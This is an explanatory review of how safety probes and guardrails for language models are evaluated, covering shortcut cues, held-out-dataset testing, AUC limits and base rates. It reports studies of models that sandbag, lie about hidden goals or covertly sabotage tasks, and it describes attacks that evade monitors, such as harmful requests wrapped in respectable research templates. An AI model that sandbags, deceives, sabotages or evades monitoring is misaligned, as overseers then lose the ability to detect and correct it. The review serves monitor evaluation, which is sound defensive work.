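The probes flagged most of the innocent requests, so harmful meaning can't have been their main cue. Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to instruction patterns and trigger words. They tested the effect of trigger words with the safe part of XSTest, a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions as harmful.

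The evidence about instruction patterns is weaker. GPT-4o rephrased only the innocent requests. If rephrasing makes a probe less likely to flag both innocent and malicious requests, the last column would look the same. Some cleaned requests are also in odd English, and rephrasing may have helped by fixing that.

These results also don't show that the models' activations lack a better signal. The training data contained no innocent requests in the style of AdvBench, so style and harmfulness coincided in nearly every example. When the researchers asked the models directly whether requests were malicious, they were 96.5% to 100% accurate. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use it. But that test used the original requests, which Naive Bayes could also have classified accurately. For a fair comparison, the models would also have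 to judge the cleaned requests correctly.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) after filtering out text that gives the behaviour away, such as a system prompt that asks for it or reasoning in which the model admits to it. Researchers usually apply the same filter when they evaluate monitors that read a model's output. With the filter, the probes' AUC fell by 8 to 38 points out of 100, depending on the setting. A probe that reads the revealing text therefore has an unfair advantage over an output monitor that doesn't.

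Filtering can also remove too much. If a researcher deletes an instruction to sandbag from the model's input, the model no longer has that reason to sandbag. The study therefore also trained model organisms that show a behaviour without stating it. On these models, the bias probe's AUC was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. The sandbagging probe's AUC was 0.51, barely better than chance, compared with 0.89. Training a model to behave differently also alters its activations, which could account for part of the drop, but the result fits the near-chance scores that Cooney's team found on trained lies.

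Some researchers have used probes to argue that models recognise when someone is testing them. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* partly separated a prompt's purpose from its format and genre, and found that the probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks. The probes did not generalise to free-form prompts.

### Scores far below chance

The largest drop in AUC comes from *The Illusion of Intent* (2026), which tested probes for malicious intent on several language models. AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed highly predictive words from the prompts. They conclude that the probes, which they call "sophisticated keyword counters" in the title, relied on surface features.

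With no keywords left, a pure keyword counter would give every prompt the same score, and its AUC would be 0.5. But the malicious prompts nearly always scored lower than the benign ones, so something in the edited prompts still separated the two groups.

Some of the features a probe adds up can raise its score while others lower it. Suppose the keywords in malicious prompts contribute 5 points to the probe's sum and everything else about those prompts contributes −2, while benign prompts get 0 for both. The totals are 3 and 0, so every malicious prompt ranks higher and the AUC is 1. Deleting the keywords leaves −2 and 0, and the AUC drops to 0. Training would have done little to correct the −2, because the keywords outweighed it in every training example. Another possibility is that the deletions left gaps and broken sentences mostly in the malicious prompts, and the probe happened to score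 broken text low. Either way, the result is good evidence that the probe depended heavily on the deleted words, but it doesn't show that the probe used nothing else.

Some near-zero results have a simpler cause than a reversed ranking. Wang's team found accuracies close to 0% on certain unfamiliar datasets that contained only malicious requests. A probe that labels every request in such a dataset benign scores 0%, whether or not it ranks requests in reverse.

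Removing keywords may destroy the property the probe is supposed to detect. "How do I make a bomb?" without its last word is no longer a malicious request, and even a perfect detector of malicious intent should stop flagging it. An auditor can check for this by showing the edited prompts to people who haven't seen the originals and asking which are still malicious. Deleting the same number of ordinary words from the malicious and benign prompts would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from deleting any words at all. Refitting the probe on the edited prompts would show whether they still contain a usable signal.

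Rewriting the prompts avoids much of the problem. *The Illusion of Intent* also uses pairs of benign and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. One such pair could be "How do I stop someone hacking my email?" and "How do I hack someone's email and stop them noticing?" Vocabulary is then a much weaker clue to intent. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on these pairs. Training on similar pairs made the probes substantially more robust, though only in a preliminary pilot.

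There is also evidence that some probes detect more than the words in the text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes often flag harmless prompts containing technical terms from biology, but that they still work, with AUCs of up to 0.9885, on models that have learned to communicate in a cipher that replaces individual characters. A keyword search would fail on the enciphered text, but the model has to decode it, and the probe could be responding to the decoded keywords.

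*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) found that a detector based on six small model variants ranked every harmful prompt above every XSTest prompt, for an AUC of 1.000. This result can be compatible with Wang's high false-positive rates on the same benchmark, because a detector that ranks prompts perfectly will still raise many false alarms if its threshold is too low. A word-count baseline on the same prompts would show how well word counts alone can separate them.

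### What activations can add to a visible text

However well a probe performs, there is a mathematical limit on what it can add to the text. Let *O* be everything an observer can see at the moment of the reading, *A* the model's activation and *Y* the outcome that the probe predicts, such as whether the model will refuse. Gao assumes that *O* includes all the text the model has processed and that the model's weights are fixed. The same text then always produces the same activation, so *A* = *f*(*O*), where *f* is the model's computation. It follows that

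*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *A* reveals about *Y* to someone who already has *O*. It is zero because someone who has the text could compute the activation from it. Any rule *h* that turns an activation into a verdict, *h*(*A*), also gives a rule that turns text into a verdict, *h*(*f*(*O*)). The best possible text classifier is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe. Pimentel's team had earlier proved that BERT's activations can't provide more information about a sentence's grammatical structure than the sentence itself.

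The theorem does not make probes useless, because "best possible" includes a classifier that runs a complete copy of the monitored model. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model reads a list of an ant's moves on a grid, then judges a proposed final position. The moves determine the correct answer, so a program that followed them would be right every time. The researchers designed the task so that the proposed position alone gave no information about the answer, and a classifier that saw only the position therefore scored 0.500. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70, while a measure based on the model's own output scored 0.59. The model had apparently done part of the calculation, and the probe could use the result without repeating the work.

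When a probe beats a text classifier, the text contained the information that the classifier failed to extract. The probe may have needed less computation or fewer training examples, and either would be a good reason to use it. Gao points out that a higher score alone doesn't establish either advantage. The developer has to compare the methods with equal resources, or plot how each improves as the training set grows.

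The same study of probes on answers also covered the more usual setting, where the model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is right. A baseline using ten features of the answer's text matched or beat the probes there, so the visible text may be enough for this prediction.

### Claims about hidden intent

Researchers often describe a high score as the detection of an intention. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) infers from AUCs above 0.9 that "harmful intent" is largely linearly separable in a model's activations. *I've Decided to Leak* (2025) reports AUCs of at least 0.9 for probes that predict, before the model has written anything, whether it will reveal its confidential system prompt, and presents this as a basis for "intention-based detection". The probes worked on new system prompts and new attacks, so they could be useful for prevention. But the prompt is the only text at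 that point, and the probes may be picking up wording that makes some attacks more effective. A text classifier trained on the same prompts and outcomes would show how much of the score the wording explains.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a very accurate probe for detecting attacks hidden in the material that a computer-using agent reads. It compares the probe with a single number computed from the text, and uses harmless visual changes as a further control. The paper concludes that the high AUC is not enough to show that the probe detects malicious content, though the probe may still respond partly to meaning.

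Gao's argument implies that a probe's success on fully visible text cannot be evidence of privileged information or hidden intent. The model could still have an intention, as one step in the computation from prompt to response, and that intention could be hidden in the ordinary sense that a reader wouldn't guess it. Mallen's models made deliberate errors whenever the prompt contained the name Bob. The name is visible, but only someone who knows how the models were trained, or has seen enough of their answers, would know what it meant. A text classifier trained on those answers could learn the rule, so a probe that also learned it would not thereby be shown to have found a secret state.

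A probe can detect something a text monitor can't when the monitor sees only part of the model's input. Suppose that in half of a set of conversations, a secret system prompt tells the model to give a wrong answer on purpose. In the other half, the model makes an honest mistake, and its reply is word for word the same. A monitor that reads only the reply has an AUC of 0.5 for distinguishing the two cases. A probe could reach 1.0, because the model's activations also depend on the system prompt. The activations carry one bit of information about whether the error was deliberate that the reply lacks. If the operator also shows the monitor the system prompt, the activations add no information.

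This is a real advantage for a probe when an operator can't pass on the whole input, for example because the system prompt is confidential. Gao requires anyone who claims such an advantage to state what the text monitor did not see. In the example, it would be accurate to say that the probe detects traces of an instruction to give wrong answers. To be called a detector of hidden intent, it would also have to work on a model that deliberately gives wrong answers without such an instruction. The sandbagging probe's AUC of 0.51 on model organisms shows how far short of that a probe can fall.

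## Testing on data from sources not used in training

A probe that beats every text baseline on its benchmark can still fail on text from other sources. The sandbagging probe, for example, dropped almost to chance on models that had learned to sandbag in training. Testing it only on more of the original data would not have revealed this failure.

### What a random split estimates

Developers usually shuffle their labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, a common refinement, they divide the shuffled examples into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. Either way, the test examples come from the same collection as the training examples. The score is a good estimate of how the instrument would do on more examples from that collection, mixed in the same proportions.

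An operator wants to know how the instrument will perform on users' prompts, which come from different sources than the training data. Suppose a developer combines 5,000 attacks written by contractors, who all use capital letters correctly, with 5,000 harmless questions from a forum where nobody does. A classifier that checks only for correct capitalization would get every example right on any random split of this data. Testing it on harmless questions from a forum where people capitalize correctly would reveal the problem, because it would label them as attacks.

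### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing applies this idea to a whole benchmark. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses it to test probes that detect malicious prompts. The benchmark combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful help, jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model reads, such as an email) and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless prompts include general questions and emails from the energy company Enron. The main probe is a logistic regression on the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message.

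The test works as follows:

1. Set one dataset aside, such as the Enron emails.
2. Train a new probe on all the other datasets.
3. Use that probe to score the Enron emails.
4. Put the Enron emails back, set the next dataset aside, and repeat until every dataset has had its turn.
5. Calculate the accuracy on each dataset, and one AUC from all the held-out scores together.

Fomin merged two password datasets because they shared a system prompt, then ran 17 rounds of testing, each with one source held out of training. The AUC was 0.912 on the held-out sources, compared with 0.996 in cross-validation. This means a random malicious prompt scored below a random harmless one about once in 11 comparisons, rather than about once in 250.

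The gap is 8.4 points (a point is 0.01 AUC), compared with 8.0 for Gemma 3 27B and 15.4 and 16.5 for two small Qwen models. All four models had cross-validation AUCs of at least 0.996, so those scores did not predict which probes would do better on held-out sources. For the other three models, Fomin chose the layer by accuracy on held-out sources, which if anything makes their gaps look smaller.

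Six of the datasets come with an official test set, which allows a comparison source by source. The table gives accuracies for the Llama probe:

| Dataset | Share malicious | New examples, source used in training | Source left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, injections) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks, role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
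| Enron (emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (political bias, overrides) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples, and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so small differences mean little. The drops of 17 to 25 points on four of the datasets are too large to dismiss. The size of the drop also depends on the monitored model. When Fomin held out InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama 3.1 8B probe detected 98.9% of them and the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

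### Why one-sided datasets invite a shortcut

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so anything that identifies one of these sources, such as the layout of an email, also reveals the label. Suppose a classifier were given only the name of each prompt's dataset, and not its text, and scored the prompt by the share of malicious prompts in that dataset. Based on the sizes and shares that Fomin lists, its AUC on the full benchmark would be about 0.97, which is higher than the real probe's 0.912 on held-out sources.

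The activations contain enough information for this shortcut. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the source dataset from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. With the raw activations that the main probe uses, accuracy was 89.1%.

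This shows that a probe could use a prompt's source to classify it, but not that it does. Half the prompts in Jayavibhav are malicious, so within that dataset a prompt's source doesn't help classify it. Yet the probe classified 94.5% of new Jayavibhav prompts correctly when it had trained on others from the same dataset. It must have learned some other difference between the malicious and benign prompts there, perhaps the way the dataset's compiler wrote or selected attacks, that works much less well on other datasets. Balancing malicious and benign prompts in every dataset would stop a probe from using the source as a shortcut, but it could still rely on differences like this.

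Fomin also tried to remove the shortcuts. Deleting 14 autoencoder features whose weights depended heavily on particular datasets changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst remedy removed the directions in the activations that best identify the source. It raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, so those directions seem to carry information about attacks as well as sources.

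### How far to trust the gap

The held-out AUC of 0.912 may be distorted because it pools scores from 17 differently fitted probes, some of which may give higher scores overall than others. Suppose one probe scores a malicious prompt 0.9 and a harmless one 0.7, while a second probe, on another dataset, scores a malicious prompt 0.5 and a harmless one 0.2. Each probe ranks its own pair correctly, for an AUC of 1. When the scores are pooled, one of the four comparisons is wrong because the second probe's malicious prompt scores lower than the first probe's harmless one, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. Cross-validation is less affected because its five probes train on nearly the same mixture.

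For smaller data sets, *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports that pooling scores from separate test sets can bias an AUC badly. Averaging the AUCs from each test set removes the bias, but the result is noisy when data are scarce. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024), models trained on random data had AUCs consistently below 0.5, when they should have averaged 0.5. This happens because holding out a positive example leaves fewer positives to train on, which lowers that example's score, while holding out a negative raises its score.

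Fomin's design could produce the same effect on a larger scale. Removing Mosscap lowers the malicious share of the training data from 47% to 41%, and removing Enron raises it to 52%. Fomin weighted the two classes equally during training, which should cancel most of this effect, but the probes may still differ in other ways.

The remedy is to measure performance within each dataset that contains both kinds of prompt, where a single probe produces all the scores. On five such datasets, Fomin reports an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points between cross-validation and held-out testing. Neither pooling nor datasets with only one kind of prompt can explain this gap. It could still reflect a badly placed threshold rather than poor ranking, so an auditor should also report the AUC within each mixed dataset.

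Fomin gives a gap of 41.1 points when the calculation includes a sixth mixed dataset, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. This figure is unreliable because it would require accuracy on BIPIA to fall by about 90 points. The main probe still classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly when Fomin held it out, so the fall can't exceed 37 points. The 41.1-point gap may come from an earlier layer, where accuracy on BIPIA was below 10%.

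Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor with an interest in showing that rival products are weaker than their benchmarks suggest, and the paper also compares the probe with detectors from other companies. But the main finding is unflattering to Fomin's own probe, and the code is public, so others can check the finding.

A score on a held-out dataset estimates how a probe will perform on the next source its developer hasn't seen, rather than on familiar attacks. That estimate is relevant even though developers would train a deployed probe on every available dataset. The test can be too lenient if the held-out data duplicates or closely resembles the training data. About a tenth of the prompts in Fomin's benchmark, all of them harmless, have exact copies in another dataset, so a probe may have trained on copies of its test prompts. Fomin's benchmark also has two collections of direct harmful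 requests. The share caught was 71.1% when the probe could train on one of them, but fell to 44.6% when both were held out.

### Naming the shift

"Out-of-distribution" covers any difference between training and test data, so an audit should say which difference it tested. At least seven matter for language-model monitors:

| Shift | What differs from the training data | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
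| Source | Who collected or wrote the examples | Fomin leaves out one dataset at a time |
| Topic | The subject or type of attack | Fomin leaves out all direct harmful requests |
| Language | The language of the prompt or reply | A probe trained on English reads Bengali |
| Length | The number of tokens | Kramár and colleagues bury an attack in a huge body of code |
| Turns | The number of exchanges | A conversation becomes malicious only after several messages |
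| Tool use | Whether the model acts through software | An attack arrives in a tool's output |
| Author of the response | Which model wrote the replies | A probe trained on other models' lies reads the monitored model's own |

Most tests change several things at once. In Fomin's benchmark, the probe caught 55.8% of a multilingual jailbreak dataset that differs from the rest in both source and language. To find out which difference caused a failure, an auditor needs test sets that change one thing at a time, such as translations of the same prompts.

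### Which shifts hurt the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues used several specific distribution shifts to test probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data included short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but no long prompts or jailbreaks. The researchers made long test prompts, most close to a million tokens, by adding code before or after a request.

They also compared ways of combining the scores of individual tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight and takes a weighted average over the whole prompt. The design they selected takes that weighted average within every window of ten tokens and reports the highest. The table gives error rates at each method's chosen threshold:

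| Method | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
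| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

Longer prompts hurt the probes' performance most. The linear probe that averages all tokens caught six in seven short attacks but almost no long ones, because the harmless code dominated the average. Using the highest running average, as Cunningham's team did, fixes this but gives the probe hundreds of thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. This design flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The ten-token window with learned weights caught nearly all the long attacks with far fewer false alarms.

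Training on long prompts worked about as well as changing the probe's design, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the design change was the cheaper way to handle length. Design also mattered much more than the random weights each probe starts from. Moving from the simplest linear probe to the best design cut the overall error by 3.9 percentage points, while choosing the best of 100 random starts typically cut it by 0.3.

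Neither solution handled every shift. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, although its training data included conversations of that type. It also missed 42.5% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Some of the errors in the table may come from thresholds that don't suit the new data rather than from poor ranking.

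An average error rate can also hide a serious failure. Kramár and colleagues combine all the error rates into one number, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. That weighting is sensible for a product with many harmless users, but it gives the linear averaging probe an error of only 6.2% even though the probe misses 99% of long attacks. The team works for the company that deployed the probes, and outsiders can't fully repeat the tests because some of the data is internal.

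### A probe that carried over from synthetic to real prompts

McKenzie and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with their probes for high-stakes interactions. They trained the probes only on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets that included medical notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful replies. Five of the datasets contain natural text, and the sixth, which covers tool use, is synthetic. The best probes had a mean AUC above 0.91.

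The 0.91 from McKenzie's team is almost the same as Fomin's 0.912, but McKenzie's team presents it as robust generalisation and Fomin as a failure to generalise. This is partly because Fomin compares 0.912 with a near-perfect score on familiar sources. The test designs also differ. McKenzie's team averaged over datasets that were each half high-stakes and half low-stakes, so recognising the source could not have helped the probe. Their 0.91 is therefore better evidence of transfer than a pooled AUC from one-sided datasets would be.

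When the team asked GPT-4o directly for training examples, the results contained telltale words. They instead had it invent situations first and then write prompts in varied tones, lengths and languages, and they removed examples that were too easy to classify by counting words. The finished probe still relied on some telltale words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", but stopped when the team deleted "emergency". It could also miss dangerous requests phrased in respectable language, such as one about "responsible money laundering".

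GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than whether the stakes are high. Human checks showed substantial agreement with the labels, which makes this concern less serious. The team also discarded ambiguous examples, so the test sets lacked borderline cases and were easier than real traffic in that respect.

At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes prompts, the best probe caught about 43% of high-stakes prompts, compared with about 55% for the best language-model monitor. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the test sources improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama. Operators should label some real traffic for training if they can, and keep a different source for testing, because the probe has now been trained on the first.

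### From falsehoods to sabotage

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from *Telling FIBS*, in which researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to detect replies that a model should know are false. They used 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, most of them artificial. In a typical example, a model answers a question truthfully or falsely, a user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the reply is a true or false "Yes" or "No".

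The team then tested the probes on sabotage by AI agents, which differs from the training data in topic, length, tool use and usually in who wrote the responses. They gave each agent an ordinary computing task and, in some runs, also told it to carry out a hidden side task. After every action, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and took the probe's readings on the activations for the answers "Yes" and "No". The probe's score was the difference between the two readings. An agent that had begun its side task would be lying if it said "No", so a probe that detects falsehoods could be used to detect sabotage.

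On the SHADE-Arena tasks, the best probes had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitors that read only the agents' actions. On the BashArena tasks, the AUCs were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was larger at thresholds that flagged 1% of innocent steps. On the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model.

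A probe that had learned only the style of its training data would not do this well. But the comparison with text monitors is not quite fair, because those monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning or system prompt. The probe reads activations computed from the agent's full context, presumably including the order to pursue the side task. Detecting that order can't fully explain the probe's success, because the researchers counted the steps before the agent started its side task as innocent, and the order was already present during those steps. An agent that decides on sabotage without being instructed to would be a harder test.

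The team also chose a different question for each collection, because the general one caused false alarms on BashArena's long tasks. They set the 1% thresholds on the test data. For a new type of task, an operator would have to choose the question and the threshold in advance. The choice of question mattered less on large models, changing the AUC on SHADE-Arena by at most 0.06 for Qwen models with at least nine billion parameters.

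The probes kept improving as the team increased the training data from about 3,000 to 153,000 examples. Each training set drew equally on all 28 families, so the improvement came from having more examples rather than more varied ones. Goldowsky-Dill's training set was smaller and less varied.

The same approach also worked on some of the model organisms in Cooney's study on which earlier probes had failed. In a test of whether a model was lying when it denied a hidden goal, the probe's AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight organisms, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 on the other three. The researchers argue that the model with the lowest score may not believe it has the goal it was trained to pursue, in which case its denial isn't a lie. Measuring how strongly each model favoured an honest answer to the follow-up question worked about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908 for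 the probe.

### One guardrail, two scores

Developers of guardrails, which are safety classifiers that block prompts, increasingly report scores on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a small guardrail that converts a prompt into 384 numbers representing its meaning and classifies those. Its AUC was 0.990 on what they call the in-distribution test set, where it caught 95.9% of harmful prompts. They then tried three types of attack that the classifier had not trained on:

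| Attack | Examples | Caught at the usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request followed by meaningless characters | 60 | 100% |
| Harmful request in Base64, a standard text encoding | 100 | 100% |
| Harmful request inside a respectable template, such as research | 60 | 0% |

The guardrail missed every attack of the third type, which nobody could have predicted from its AUC of 0.990. The attacks were also more familiar than they appear in the table, because the team had written a preliminary step to look for all three types. Without its Base64 decoder, the guardrail caught 7% of the encoded requests.

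Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold from the usual 0.25 to 0.03 catches all 60 disguised requests without flagging any of the 2,000 harmless test prompts. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They report that most of the disguised requests scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss them. They also say that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, but the precision they report at 0.25 implies about 120 false alarms.

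The labels "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" are also unreliable here. The harmful prompts in the main test set come from three sources that the classifier never saw in training, so for them the 0.990 is already a result on new sources. The harmless prompts in both training and testing all come from AlpacaEval. A classifier that learned to recognise AlpacaEval and block everything else would do well on every test in the paper, but would block many ordinary users. A convincing test needs both harmless prompts and attacks from new sources.

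Other recent papers separate their training and test sources more cleanly. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), each model is trained on one of three datasets and tested on the other two. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which tries to predict when a guardrail is wrong, averages results over 13 held-out datasets and also reports how many of them each method helped on. Two of its methods helped on 11. These counts are more informative than the average, which a few large gains could raise.

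### External validation in medicine

Medical researchers call a test on patients from elsewhere external validation, and the Epic Sepsis Model shows why they want one before relying on a model. Epic, a hospital records software company, developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its published AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. They found an AUC of 0.63, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports. Part of the difference came from the labels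 rather than the patients, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and the researchers used clinical criteria, as one of them explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic later released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems, where the first version had scored between 0.65 and 0.84. With the second version, the alarm threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still ranged from 14 out of 100 at one site to 37 at another.

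## Why a high AUC does not guarantee a usable alarm

The updated Epic model had a good AUC at all four health systems, but a threshold that suited one system would have missed many sepsis cases or raised too many alarms at another. AUC combines results from every possible threshold, but an operator has to choose one and handle the alarms it produces.

### What AUC averages over

Suppose a test set contains 100 benign requests. Six of them score above every harmful request, and the other 94 score below every harmful request. Each harmful request outranks 94 of the 100 benign ones, so the AUC is 0.94. An operator who can accept a false-positive rate of 5% may flag at most five benign requests. The threshold therefore has to be above the score of at least one of the six, which also puts it above every harmful request, so the monitor flags none of the harmful requests.

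A second monitor scores half of the harmful requests above every benign one and scores the other half no differently from benign requests. Its AUC is only 0.75 (the average of 1 and 0.5), but at the same 5% false-positive rate it catches more than half of the harmful requests.

AUC ranks these monitors in the wrong order for this operator because it averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1. False-positive rates below 5% make up only a twentieth of that range, so a monitor that catches nothing at those rates can still have an AUC of up to 0.95. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* describes a related complaint from medicine, that doctors do not see patients in pairs, one diseased and one healthy, so it is unclear what the chance of ranking a pair correctly means in a clinic.

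Real safety classifiers can fail in much the same way as the first monitor. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write out its reasoning and then judge whether text was safe. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught an average of 76.9% of unsafe examples and flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold to flag no more than 1% of safe examples, it caught 13.8% of unsafe ones. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests and responses, it caught 89.0% at the default threshold but only 0.4% at a 5% false-positive rate.

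The same model caught 40.0% at the 1% rate when it gave its verdict without reasoning, even though reasoning made it more accurate overall. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, including the scores of examples the model got wrong. This also happened in an 8-billion-parameter Llama without the safety training, whose estimated probability that one safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. A threshold can't separate such a mistake from a correct detection made with the same confidence. Combining the scores produced with and without reasoning kept most of the benefits of each.

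### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good pair of error rates can produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A million requests include 100 harmful ones, of which the monitor catches 90. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign requests, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are correct. In general,

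share of alarms that are correct = π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*)

where π is the base rate (the share of requests that are harmful), *T* is the true-positive rate and *F* is the false-positive rate. Neither *T* nor *F* depends on the base rate, and nor does AUC. A benchmark that is half harmful can therefore give an accurate AUC and a very misleading impression of how many alarms will be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one benign request in 11,000.

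*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes this problem in computer security, using the example of a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 raises about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are correct. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and factories which suggest that operators lose faith in an alarm when about half its warnings are false. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that computer security researchers still don't clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

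*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they later attributed to the base rate. They still thought it better to have analysts sift through the alarms than to risk missing an attack. Whether that is practical depends on how many alarms there are. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the alarms from the monitor in the example would take about 840 hours for every 90 harmful requests it finds.

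A second monitor can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the operator sends the 10,089 flagged requests to a slower monitor with the same error rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's. It flags 81 of the 90 harmful requests and about 100 of the benign ones, so 45% of the final alarms are correct. A cascade like the one Kramár's team recommends can therefore use a probe whose own alarms are mostly false. The gain is smaller if both monitors make mistakes on the same text, which is likely if they were trained on similar data.

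*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) claims that the rates on an ROC curve are irrelevant to choosing a treatment, because a doctor needs to know how likely a flagged patient is to be ill. That is too strong, since anyone who knows the base rate can calculate this probability from the two rates. But it is a fair criticism of researchers who publish the rates without considering how common the condition is.

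AUC can guarantee a useful operating point only when positives are fairly common. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) proves that if an operator needs the true-positive rate to be at least *C* times the false-positive rate, an AUC of at least *C*/2 ensures that some threshold achieves it. If 40% of requests are harmful and half the alarms must be correct, *C* is 1.5 and an AUC of 0.75 is enough. If only 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, *C* is 9,999 and the guarantee would require an AUC of 4,999.5, but AUC cannot exceed 1. Even when the guarantee applies, that threshold may be impractical, for example because it catches almost nothing.

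### What counts as one alarm

A false-positive rate is also incomplete until the operator says what it is a share *of*. An AI agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and a monitor that scores each step has a new chance to raise a false alarm every time. If each harmless step has probability *p* of raising one, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of *n* steps is

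1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

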